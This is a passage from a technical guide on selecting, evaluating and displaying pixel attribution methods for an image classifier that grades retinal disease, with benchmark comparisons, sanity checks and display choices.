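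Elisha and colleagues tested the adapted methods on four networks and three collections of photographs. The paper's "ten methods" are five for convolutional networks and five for transformers, with iterated integrated attributions (IIA) in both lists. IIA extends integrated gradients to a network's internal layers. In each test, the researchers blacked out the highest-ranked pixels in steps and tracked the class probabilities. On the contrast between two classes, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, IIA scored 25.1 (higher is better), Grad-CAM 22.6, Score-CAM 22.1, SHAP 15.9 and integrated gradients 13.5. On the larger transformer, IIA again scored highest, with 20.1, while Chefer's LRP-based attention scored 18.5, rollout 14.7 and Grad-CAM 12.5.

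Three of the four authors also helped create IIA, so its lead needs independent confirmation. The gap between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients is more credible, though blacking out pixels may favour methods that mark compact areas. The four scores use different formulas, and one must involve some unstated scaling. It averages the fall in probability over at least five classes, so it can't exceed 0.2, yet the reported values reach 46.6. Comparisons between the scores therefore mean little, and the higher scores for group questions are weak evidence for Elisha and colleagues' conclusion that those questions are easier to answer.

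Elisha and colleagues found that the ranking of the methods hardly changed across the four kinds of question. They do not emphasise this result, but it is the most useful one for the team. Score-CAM overtook Grad-CAM only once, on one network and one set of photographs. This suggests that the team should express "Why grade 3 and not grade 2?" through the target and choose the method on other grounds.

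### A selection table, and a shortlist for the retina

The remaining grounds for choosing a method are access, architecture, the size of the relevant feature, whether the attributions need signs, and computing time. Boggust and colleagues timed 11 methods on a ResNet-50 with a 224-pixel photograph, to the nearest order of magnitude. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM took about 0.01 seconds, integrated gradients about 0.1 seconds, and LIME, Kernel SHAP and XRAI about 10 seconds. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports similar times of 0.014 seconds for Grad-CAM and 0.25 for integrated gradients. The card for RISE lists about 0.1 seconds, which is hard to reconcile with the thousands of network runs it needs, so anyone considering RISE should time it first. A convolutional network needs roughly five times the computation for a 512-pixel photograph as for a 224-pixel one, because the larger photograph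 has about five times as many pixels.

| Criterion | Situation | Candidates | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Label only | ReX | Ignores score changes that leave the label the same |
| Model access | Class scores only | Occlusion, LIME, Kernel SHAP, RISE, ShapBPT | Results depend on the fill |
| Model access | Full access | Any method that suits the architecture | Use the criteria below |
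| Architecture | Convolutional network | Integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, LRP | Name the layer or the LRP rules |
| Architecture | Original-design transformer | AttnLRP, Chefer's method, integrated gradients | Rollout is the same for every class |
| Architecture | Newer transformer | Integrated gradients, occlusion, Grad-CAM | Avoid Grad-CAM if attention is linear |
| Feature size | A few pixels | Integrated gradients, Expected Gradients, LRP, small-patch occlusion | Pixel maps look speckled |
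| Feature size | A large region | Grad-CAM, XRAI, ShapBPT, RISE | Edges may come from the segmentation |
| Feature size | The whole image, e.g. colour or exposure | Change the property directly and rerun the network | Maps of regions can't express it |
| Sign | Evidence for and against | Integrated gradients, Expected Gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion, Kernel SHAP, ShapBPT | The sign is relative to the baseline |
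| Contrast | Why A and not B | Any signed method on f_A − f_B; Grad-CAM without its ReLU | Keep the baseline the same for both classes |
| Time per image | About 0.01 seconds | Plain gradient, Grad-CAM | Gradients fail where the score is flat |
| Time per image | 0.1 to 1 second | Integrated gradients, Expected Gradients | Check that the values add up |
| Time per image | 10 seconds or more | Occlusion, LIME, Kernel SHAP, XRAI | LIME and Kernel SHAP vary between runs |

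Suppose the retinal team has full access to a convolutional network with five outputs, one per grade. Doctors want to know why an eye received grade 3 and not grade 2. The evidence ranges from microaneurysms a few pixels wide to large hemorrhages, some of it may count against grade 3, and several seconds per eye are acceptable. Four methods fit, all applied to the difference between the two logits:

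1. Integrated gradients with a heavily blurred baseline. It has pixel resolution, keeps the sign and gives the same map every time.
2. Expected Gradients with healthy eyes as baselines. It makes the comparison doctors are most familiar with, and a fixed set of baselines and path positions makes it repeatable.
3. Occlusion with small patches. Doctors can easily understand "the score fell by this much when we covered this spot". It will miss lesions that can stand in for one another, and it needs nearly 4,000 runs per photograph.
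4. Grad-CAM without its ReLU. It can't separate a microaneurysm from the tissue around it, but it is fast and did much better than integrated gradients in the contrastive tests on convolutional networks. For an original-design transformer, AttnLRP would take its place.

The plain gradient is unsuitable because it vanishes where the score is flat, and Guided Backpropagation is unsuitable because its maps barely change from one class to another. LIME and Kernel SHAP vary between runs, which the radiologist considered unacceptable. ShapBPT would be the first backup because it divides credit between interchangeable lesions, but it may merge the smallest ones into the background.

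A developer on the same team who suspects that the network recognises which camera took each photograph needs a different method. Grad-CAM is fast enough to run on every photograph in the collection, and averaging the maps for each camera would show whether they consistently highlight the same corner.

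## Testing whether an attribution reflects the model

The four methods on the retinal team's shortlist (integrated gradients, Expected Gradients, occlusion and Grad-CAM) all fit the doctors' question, but they may not describe this particular network well. The team has no correct attribution to compare them with, so it can instead work out how a faithful attribution should behave when the photograph or the network changes, and test whether each method's attributions behave that way.

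A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Draw at least 100 photographs, with every grade equally represented, and compute all four attributions for each.
2. Add three dummy maps that don't depend on the network: random numbers, the output of an edge detector, and a smooth blob in the middle of the picture.
3. Replace the network's weights with random ones and check that the attributions change.
4. Remove pixels in order of attribution and record the score, using at least two different fills.
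5. Train a copy of the network with a planted shortcut and see which methods find it.
6. Compare the surviving methods on robustness and complexity.

### Removing pixels in order

Petsiuk and colleagues, who developed RISE, also proposed two widely used tests of faithfulness, deletion and insertion. Deletion replaces the pixels of the photograph with a fill such as black, starting with those that have the highest attribution, and reruns the network after every step. If the attribution is faithful, the score should fall early, so a small area under the score curve is good.

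Suppose two methods explain the same eye and the software removes the pixels in quarters:

| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, method A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score, method B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Averaging each pair of neighbouring scores and multiplying by the step of 0.25 gives the areas:

A: 0.25 × (0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.325

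B: 0.25 × (0.85 + 0.70 + 0.45 + 0.20) = 0.55

Method A does better. The area can't be near zero here, because it would have been 0.20 even if the score had fallen to 0.1 at the first step. Areas are therefore comparable only between methods that explain the same network and the same photographs.

Insertion instead starts with a blurred copy and restores the sharp pixels, again beginning with the highest attribution, so a large area under the score curve is good. Scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 would give an area of 0.70. In both tests, the team should track the difference between the logits for grades 3 and 2, because that is what its attributions explain.

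Deletion and insertion depend only on how a map ranks the pixels, so a map that gives a hemorrhage 100 times the value of its surroundings gets the same area as one that gives it 1% more. Other metrics use the values themselves. Faithfulness Correlation, for instance, fills in random groups of pixels and correlates the fall in probability with each group's total attribution.

The dummy maps can be used to check whether such a metric distinguishes an explanation from noise. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) applied 14 metrics to nine attribution methods and the three kinds of dummy listed above. None of the six faithfulness metrics ranked all three dummies low on every network and dataset. On a ResNet-50, deletion gave the random map a good rank, probably because blacking out scattered pixels damages the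 whole image, while blacking out one compact area leaves the rest intact. Stassin and colleagues also observe that speckled gradient maps usually beat other maps on these metrics. They advise comparing only methods whose maps look alike, which is a problem for a team choosing between integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, whose maps look different. Averaging every attribution over patches of the same size and then removing whole patches would make the comparison fairer, although the patch version of deletion also ranked the random map well.

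### Unnatural images, and attempts to correct for them

The main objection to removal tests also applies to occlusion and similar methods. The score may fall because the altered image looks strange rather than because evidence has been removed. In *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, Gomez and Mouchère (2023) report that their network recognised 76.6% of untouched bird photographs but only 44.1% of photographs masked as in these tests. When they added masked images to the training, accuracy rose to 57.2% on masked photographs and fell to 74.1% on untouched ones. Much of the original fall therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with masked images.

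The fill also changes which method ranks highest. Stassin and colleagues ranked the same maps with black, white, random and uniform fills and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For deletion, τ was below 0.2 between some pairs of fills, which means the two rankings put fewer than 60% of the pairs of methods in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

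Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as a remedy, in a method called ROAR (remove and retrain). ROAR replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every image in the dataset with a fill value, trains a new network on the modified images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network has trained on filled images, a drop in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels held real information.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a flaw in this reasoning. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of the picture. A good attribution marks the object, so ROAR blacks out the object's location. The retrained network can then read the answer from the position of the black patch, its accuracy stays high, and the good attribution gets a bad result. Rong and colleagues express the problem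 in terms of mutual information I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The information that a filled image x′ contains about the class C is I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′), where M is the mask of removed pixels. The test should measure only the first term, the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the information in the mask's shape. If the fill is a recognisable colour, the network can reconstruct the mask from the image, so the last term becomes zero and the mask's shape affects the result in full.

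Because ROAR retrains the network, it also tests what a network could learn from the data rather than what the team's network did learn. Suppose the team's network relies on the camera notch and a faithful attribution marks it. A new network trained on photographs without the notch would learn from the lesions and do well, so ROAR would give the faithful attribution a poor result.

Rong and colleagues' own test, ROAD (remove and debias), uses the original network without retraining it, which saves up to 99% of the computation. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so the mask is hard to detect. Rankings of attribution methods then depend much less on whether the most or the least relevant pixels are removed first.

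ROAD has its own bias, though: a smooth map can score higher without being more faithful to the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) blurred finished attributions, or replaced each value with the largest one nearby. Neither operation uses the network, so neither can add information about it, yet both improved the results on ROAR and, in most comparisons, on ROAD. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids leakage by using masks that don't depend on the image, the class or the attribution method, and by matching the training images to the test images.

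The retinal team trains its own network, so it can include photographs with randomly placed filled patches from the start. The network it tests is then the one doctors will use. Training this way may only slightly reduce accuracy on unmasked photographs. On medical images of the bowel, Gomez and Mouchère combined masked training images with a different loss function, which raised accuracy on masked images from 73.3% to 80.6% and lowered it on unmasked ones from 83.9% to 83.4%.

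### Scrambling the network

If an attribution reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) by randomizing the weights layer by layer from output to input. They reported that networks with random weights produced explanations very similar to those of trained networks.

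In *A Note about*, their reply to that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result for integrated gradients to two choices in the analysis. The experiment used MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits in which nearly 80% of the pixels are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients assigns zero to all those pixels, and two maps that share so many zeros have a rank correlation close to 1 even if their other values are unrelated. When they compared only the pixels of the digit itself, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Two maps made by multiplying the same digit by different sets of random numbers had a correlation of 0.42, so the remaining correlation came from the image.

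The other choice was to drop the sign of each attribution. Suppose three pixels have attributions of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 in the trained network and −0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 in the random one. The two maps have opposite signs at every pixel, but their absolute values are identical. When the signs were kept, the correlation in the MNIST experiment fell to zero. A display that drops the sign can therefore make a trained and a random network look alike.

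Sundararajan and Taly are two of the three people who introduced integrated gradients, so they had an interest in the outcome. But their argument is easy to verify. Their reply covers only one method on one dataset, and they say explicitly that it doesn't show attribution methods to be trustworthy.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo and colleagues, reports how closely a model's attribution maps correlate before and after its weights are randomised from the top layer down, both with and without the sign of the attributions. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as the weights did. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Integrated gradients and Gradient × Input passed by signed correlation, which fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. However, a bird remained recognisable in their maps after several more blocks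 of layers had been randomised, so a person looking at the maps could easily think they still reflected the trained model.

A companion test trains a second network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network has learned no real connection between image and label, so its attributions should differ from those of the properly trained network. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but the Guided Backpropagation map still had positive values over most of the digit.

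Whether a method fails a sanity check depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed. In an ordinary photograph, the object that determines the label usually also has the strongest edges, so maps from a trained and a random network can match for that reason alone. The original check therefore doesn't prove that Guided Backpropagation maps are always independent of the model, although the method remains unsuitable for comparing grades.

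Passing this check proves little by itself. In the experiments of Stassin and colleagues, the random dummy ranked well on it, because a map that changes on every run also changes when the network does. The retinal team should therefore run each method twice on the trained network before scrambling anything, and use the same baseline eyes for Expected Gradients in both conditions. It should keep the signs and leave out the black border around the retina. Blurring hardly changes most of that border, so integrated gradients with a blurred baseline gives it values near zero in any network, as on MNIST.

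### Planting a known cause

Another approach is to plant a fault in the network and see whether the attributions reveal it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, did this with trojans, hidden associations between a trigger and a wrong label. They pasted a 64-by-64-pixel patch into one in every 3,000 training images and changed the label. One trigger, a smiley-face emoji, made a ResNet-50 classify images as "bullfrog". The triggers worked on at least 85% of the intended images, while the network's overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

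Casper and colleagues then ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images that contained a trigger patch. They measured each method's pixel-by-pixel distance from the correct map, which had the value 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. Most methods beat an edge detector most of the time. But only occlusion frequently beat a blank map, which has the value 0 everywhere. The other 15 methods nearly always did worse than the blank map.

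A map can score worse than the blank map and still show where the trigger is. The trigger patch covers 4,096 of the image's 50,176 pixels, so the blank map's total error is 4,096. Suppose a map gives 1 to a tenth of the trigger's pixels, 0 to the rest of the trigger, and 0.02 to every pixel outside it. Its error is higher, at 3,686 + 922 = 4,608, but anyone looking at it would find the trigger immediately. Casper and colleagues accept that a map needn't cover the whole trigger to be informative, but reply that the blank map is easy to beat, since marking a single pixel of the trigger and nothing else would be enough. Both points are correct. The test shows that most methods put a lot of attribution outside the trigger, but not that a person would fail to find the trigger.

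A revised version of the experiment added a second network and used correlation instead of distance, which removes the blank map from the comparison. Occlusion again performed clearly best, and was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. This makes its lead more believable, but the task favors occlusion because the trigger is a compact square, and covering it removes the cause of the wrong answer. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion has difficulty with small features, large features and sets of features, and the lesions of a diseased retina include all three.

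The retinal team could paste a faint mark into a corner of some training photographs, label those eyes as grade 4, train a copy of its network on them, and check whether the attribution method highlights the mark. It should test one mark the size of a microaneurysm and another the size of a large hemorrhage. The share of the highest-ranked pixels that fall inside the mark is a better measure than distance, because it doesn't require the map to fill the mark. If a method misses an obvious planted cue, the team should have little trust in it to find subtle ones. Finding the cue is weaker evidence in the method's favor, because the network trained on marked photographs is not the one doctors will use.

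### Robustness and complexity

Robustness metrics measure how much an attribution A changes when the image x changes slightly. Max-Sensitivity adds small random alterations δ and records the largest change:

max over δ of ‖A(x + δ) − A(x)‖

The Local Lipschitz Estimate divides the change in the attribution by the change in the image. Other metrics divide by the change in the network's output or internal signals, because an attribution should change if the network's computation does.

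Robustness doesn't imply faithfulness. The blob dummy is perfectly robust because it never changes, but it is uninformative. Stassin and colleagues also found that the edge detector scored among the best methods on Local Lipschitz Estimate, and they prefer Max-Sensitivity or its average version, Avg-Sensitivity. The two metrics produced almost identical rankings of the methods, so the team needs only one.

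Complexity metrics measure how spread out an attribution is. Sparseness uses the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, and Effective Complexity counts the values above a threshold. A metric that is itself named Complexity computes the entropy of the pixels' shares p_i of the total attribution:

−Σ_i p_i ln p_i

Complexity is 0 for a map concentrated on one pixel and ln n for a map spread evenly over n pixels. Sparseness and Complexity gave nearly identical rankings, so computing both adds little.

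### The LATEC benchmark: 17 methods and 20 metrics

Most comparisons use only a few metrics, so the choice of metric can determine which method ranks best. Klein and colleagues built the LATEC benchmark to measure this risk. It applies 17 attribution methods to images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, with three datasets and three networks for each data type. The image datasets include cross-sectional retinal scans.

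The 20 metrics consist of 11 for faithfulness, six for robustness and three for complexity. Fourteen methods work on each of the two convolutional networks and all 17 work on the transformer, which makes 45 pairs of method and network. With three datasets and 20 metrics, that gives 2,700 combinations for images and the same number for scans. Point clouds add only 2,160 because the three Grad-CAM-type methods don't apply to them, which brings the total to 7,560.

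Klein and colleagues took the median score for each metric and converted the scores to ranks, because the metrics use different scales. They then tested whether a method's ranks across metrics of the same kind varied less than random ranks would. The ranks varied less in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, Gradient × Input, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT. Most metrics ranked Kernel SHAP poorly, so consistent ranks do not show that a method is good.

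The table gives ranks for the image results, from 1 (best) to 17. Insertion and ROAD are two of the 11 faithfulness metrics. Each of the other two columns gives the average rank over all metrics of one kind.

| Method | Insertion | ROAD | Robustness | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 7 | 4.2 | 17.0 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 2 | 9 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| Attention rollout | 3 | 2 | 7.0 | 15.7 |
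| LRP-based attention (Chefer) | 4 | 1 | 8.2 | 12.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 5 | 12 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 | 14 | 9.3 | 2.0 |
| Raw attention | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| Gradient × Input | 8 | 15 | 9.8 | 4.3 |
| Score-CAM | 9 | 3 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 10 | 17 | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 11 | 4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Occlusion | 12 | 8 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 13 | 5 | 12.3 | 14.0 |
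| LRP | 14 | 16 | 11.2 | 1.0 |
| Plain gradient | 15 | 13 | 5.5 | 12.3 |
| Kernel SHAP | 16 | 11 | 14.5 | 14.3 |
| LIME | 17 | 10 | 14.5 | 6.7 |

Insertion and ROAD are both supposed to measure faithfulness, but the rank correlation between their columns is only 0.32. Grad-CAM and its two relatives do much better on ROAD, while integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Guided Backpropagation do much better on insertion. ROAD fills a removed pixel from its neighbours, so removing isolated pixels changes a photograph little, which puts speckled maps at a disadvantage. This fits the finding that blurring a map improves its ROAD result.

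Robustness metrics disagree too. Integrated gradients ranked first on Local Lipschitz Estimate and Max-Sensitivity, but between 11th and 13th on the other four robustness metrics. The most extreme disagreement is over Chefer's LRP-based attention, which ranked first on three faithfulness metrics and last on another. Klein and colleagues found that the risk of choosing a misleading metric was highest for the attention methods.

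Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a starting point, especially where a baseline is hard to choose. None of the 18 earlier studies they reviewed had tested it. The recommendation is well supported for images, where Expected Gradients had an average rank of just under 6 across the 11 faithfulness metrics and the best average rank for robustness. DeepLIFT SHAP did better on faithfulness, with an average rank of 4.8, but was less robust. On point clouds, Expected Gradients ranked only in the middle for faithfulness. It also came last of the 17 methods on every complexity metric for images.

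That last result shouldn't worry the team much, because Klein and colleagues doubt their own complexity metrics. All three ignore whether the highlighted pixels are next to one another. Suppose one map marks ten pixels scattered across the retina, and another marks a 32-by-32-pixel block over a hemorrhage. If the marked pixels within each map have equal values, the entropy is ln 10 = 2.3 for the scattered map and ln 1,024 = 6.9 for the block. The block scores as far more complex, though most people would call it the simpler picture. Grad-CAM always produces such blocks when it enlarges its coarse grid, so it ranks poorly even when its map looks tidy. LRP came first because it concentrates its values on very few pixels, but it ranked low on most of the faithfulness metrics.

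Rankings within one kind of data changed little between datasets and networks, except for the Grad-CAM family and LRP. This gives the retinal team some reason to use the table as a guide. But LATEC has no dummy maps, so its rankings don't show whether any of the methods did well.

### Disagreement between photographs

Even a single metric can rank the methods differently from one photograph to the next. Gomez and Mouchère measured this for 12 methods and eight faithfulness metrics on five datasets. They treated each image as a judge that ranks the methods, and computed the agreement between judges with Krippendorff's alpha:

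α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, so an alpha of 1 means all images give the same ranking and 0 means they agree no more than chance. On photographs of cars, a normally trained network gave an alpha of 0.61 for one metric and 0.07 for another, which masks the regions with the highest attribution and measures the fall in confidence. With an alpha that low, a ranking based on a handful of images would be almost useless.

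Training on masked images with the modified loss raised that value from 0.07 to 0.36, but lowered the 0.61 to 0.50. The average gain across all datasets and metrics was a modest 0.07. The effect was easier to see when Gomez and Mouchère ranked four perturbation methods by deletion on bird photographs. RISE came first for about 60% of images with normal training and more than 80% with the new training.

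No standard set of metrics exists to settle these conflicts. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorts their metrics into 41 groups, organised by the type of explanation, the context of the evaluation, and the quality the metric should capture. This helps a team notice when it has measured one quality several times and missed another, but it doesn't show which metric to trust when two from the same group disagree.

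### A worked case: head and neck cancer

Ma, Madzia-Madzou and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction*, applied the LATEC approach to one medical model. They had CT and PET scans of 651 patients, with the tumour outlined in each, and used 488 for training and 163 for testing. The model, a three-dimensional DenseNet121 convolutional network, produces a score for the risk that the cancer returns or the patient dies, rather than choosing between classes. Its concordance index was 0.66, so it correctly ordered about two-thirds of comparable pairs of patients, compared with half for guessing.

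The study compared 13 methods on 24 metrics: ten for faithfulness, five for robustness, three for complexity and six for plausibility, which here means agreement with the tumour outline. These are the average ranks, with 1 the best:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 4.5 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 10.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.7 | 10.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
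| DeepLIFT | 4.7 | 9.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 5.0 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 5.5 | 5.8 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| Kernel SHAP | 5.6 | 8.6 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| LIME | 5.7 | 7.2 | 9.3 | 11.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.7 | 5.0 | 12.7 | 8.2 |
| Gradient × Input | 5.8 | 10.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Occlusion | 6.1 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 9.7 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 7.2 | 5.2 | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| Expected Gradients | 7.7 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 5.6 |
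| Plain gradient | 8.4 | 4.2 | 7.7 | 4.7 |

Ma and colleagues considered a method clinically preferable if it ranked high on both faithfulness and plausibility, and they chose integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Both were among the top three for faithfulness, complexity and plausibility, but they were also among the three least robust methods, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the single fixed baseline. Ma and colleagues want clinicians to validate the maps before either method is put into clinical use, and they suggest testing other baselines.

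The case for these two methods is weaker than it looks from their ranks. Each method's ten faithfulness ranks have a standard deviation of about 4, so their average is uncertain by roughly 4/√10 = 1.3. Nine of the 13 methods have an average within 1.3 of the leader's, so faithfulness hardly separates them and the choice depends on complexity and plausibility.

Complexity has the fault that Klein and colleagues described. Plausibility has a problem specific to this study, because the network's input was the average of the CT scan, the PET scan and the tumour outline, which makes the tumour brighter. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Gradient × Input all multiply by the input or its difference from a baseline, and all three ranked in the top four for plausibility. Ma and colleagues credit this to the network's ability to locate features, but some of the overlap with the tumour may come from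 the multiplication. The plain gradient, which has no such multiplication, also did fairly well on plausibility, so the network probably does respond to the tumour region. Even so, agreement with an expert's outline is a weak basis for choosing a method, since such localisation scores correlate poorly with how much a map helps people.

Expected Gradients, the best all-round method in LATEC, came second to last for faithfulness here. A team can use a general benchmark to choose candidate methods, but it still needs to test them on the network it intends to use.

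### A rule for conflicting metrics

Averaging all the metrics would hide the conflicts and let three complexity metrics outvote one good test of faithfulness. The retinal team can instead apply the evidence in a fixed order:

1. Discard any metric that ranks a dummy map above most of the real methods on the team's own network. It can't distinguish an explanation from noise there.
2. Reject any method whose signed attributions survive the scrambling of the network, or that fails to beat the dummies on the remaining faithfulness metrics under every fill.
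3. Prefer one method to another on faithfulness only if it leads on most of those metrics and keeps its lead when the team redraws the sample of photographs.
4. Otherwise treat the methods as tied. Choose the one that best fits the question, then the more robust one, then the cheaper one. Use complexity only to describe the map, and leave plausibility out.

Suppose integrated gradients does better on insertion and Grad-CAM does better on ROAD, as in LATEC, and both pass the scrambling test. Under the rule, they tie on faithfulness. The doctors need to see microaneurysms a few pixels wide, so the team would choose integrated gradients and record that Grad-CAM did better on ROAD.

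## Turning attribution numbers into a picture

Integrated gradients gives the retinal team three numbers for every pixel. To make a picture from them, the software combines the colour channels, keeps or drops the sign, scales the values, clips the extremes, smooths the result, assigns colours and adds the photograph. Many libraries do most of this in one function call, so users may not realise they have made any choices.

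Sundararajan and colleagues propose four principles for a good display:

- Graphical integrity: the picture shows the numbers in their true proportions, so a pixel with twice the attribution looks twice as bright.
- Coverage: a large share of the important features is visible.
- Morphological clarity: the highlighted features have a clear form, without noise.
- Layer separation: the viewer can see both the attribution and the photograph.

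They added coverage themselves; the other three are standard in work on visualization or computer vision. The principles conflict, so no display fully satisfies all four. Even graphical integrity can only be approximate, because people don't perceive brightness in proportion to its measured value.

### Combining the colour channels

Suppose pixel A has attributions of 0.5 for red, −0.4 for green and 0.1 for blue, and pixel B has 0.2 for each channel. Common rules for merging the three values give very different results:

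| Rule | Pixel A | Pixel B | Keeps the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.2 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Mean | 0.07 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Largest value | 0.5 | 0.2 | Only if all three are negative |
| Largest absolute value | 0.5 | 0.2 | No |
| Sum of absolute values | 1.0 | 0.6 | No |
| Norm (root of the summed squares) | 0.65 | 0.35 | No |

Pixel B matters three times as much as pixel A if we sum each pixel's attributions over the colour channels, but A matters almost twice as much as B if we take the norm. Only the sum preserves completeness, so the values in the map still add up to the change in the score. But if a network responds to the difference between red and green, the two channels can have large attributions of opposite sign, which cancel out in the sum and hide a pixel whose colour matters.

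Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, found no consensus on how to merge channels, so they tried ten rules. They used a network that answers questions about a single object in an artificial scene, so they knew where the attribution should be. The squared norm did best when they measured the share of the total attribution inside the object. Squaring turns a threefold difference into a ninefold one, which concentrates the total on the strongest pixels. When they instead checked whether the highest-ranked pixels were inside the object, the largest absolute value did best.

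In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) compared four rules on photographs of barley grains and also found that none was best overall. They advise first choosing a rule for its meaning, then looking for an attribution method that performs well with it. In *Visualizing and Generalizing Integrated Attributions*, Payne, Patrick and Fernandez object to merging the channels at all and display the three as a colour picture. This might help a developer, but a doctor would have to work out what a purple pixel means, so the sum suits the retinal team better.

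### Keeping the sign and setting the scale

Dropping the sign of an attribution value makes evidence for a class look the same as evidence against it. This contributed to the dispute over randomization tests. In the retinal team's maps, a negative value is evidence for grade 2 over grade 3, so the doctors need to see which values are negative.

However, showing both signs can add clutter. Sundararajan and colleagues observed that negative values often lie right beside positive ones, probably because the network detects edges and the two signs fall on opposite sides of an edge. Less often, a whole feature is negative and counts against the class. They recommend showing experts both signs at first and hiding the negative values only if those values are mostly redundant.

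The next choice is which value gets the strongest colour. Most software uses the largest value in each image. If the largest value is 0.04 for a diseased eye and 0.0004 for a healthy one, both maps reach full strength, and the healthy eye appears to have equally strong evidence. Tětková and colleagues use one limit for a whole set of images. With a shared limit of 0.02, the strongest pixel in the healthy eye would be at 2% of full strength and look blank. They set the limit at the 99th percentile of all the values, because a shared maximum would let one extreme pixel make every other map fainter.

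A shared limit hides any pattern within a weak map, so a doctor might need a way to increase the contrast. The limit should be shared only among maps from the same method, since different methods produce values of very different sizes.

### Clipping, and the fireboat example

Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients with a black baseline to a photograph that a network had labelled "fireboat". A display with brightness proportional to attribution showed jets of water on the left, but not the boat's structure or the jets on the right.

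The display looked this way because a few pixels had very large attributions and many had small ones. Only the 500 or so pixels with the largest attributions were visible, and they accounted for 7.7% of the total. Across 63 images and three attribution methods, showing 80% of the total would have required around 150,000 of the roughly one million pixels in a 1024-by-1024 image.

Screen brightness usually runs from 0 to 255. Sundararajan and colleagues ranked the positive pixels from strongest to weakest and found the one at which the running total reached 75% of their sum. The maximum was about 25 times that pixel's value, so its brightness was 255/25, or about 10, which looks black. They then clipped the attributions at the 99th percentile, which lowers every value in the top 1% to the value at that percentile. The new maximum was only 5 times the pixel's value, so its brightness rose to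 255/5 = 51, which is visible.

Clipping improves coverage but reduces graphical integrity. It lowered the displayed ratio between the strongest pixel and the faint one from 25 to 5, so the strongest pixel now looks identical to one with a fifth of its value. In an image of a million pixels, the viewer can no longer rank the top 1%, or about 10,000 pixels. A square-root scale would give the faint pixel the same brightness, 255 × √(1/25) = 51, and keep all the pixels in order. However, it would distort ratios throughout the image, while clipping distorts only those involving the top 1%.

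Clipping also brightens weak and possibly irrelevant pixels, so more coverage isn't always better. Ophthalmologists who compared plain and clipped displays did not always prefer the one that showed more.

Some displays therefore cut off the lowest values too. Sundararajan and colleagues did this at the 30th percentile for retinal images. They describe the step both as raising lower values to the limit, which could leave a faint tint over the background, and as setting them to zero, which makes the background black. A reader can't tell which version the doctors saw.

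Percentiles also depend on which pixels the software counts. A round retina that just fits inside a square photograph leaves about 21% of the pixels as black border. If the border has zero attribution and the map shows absolute values, a cut at the 30th percentile removes only about 11% of the retina. The team should calculate percentiles from the retina's pixels only.

### Smoothing and cleaning up

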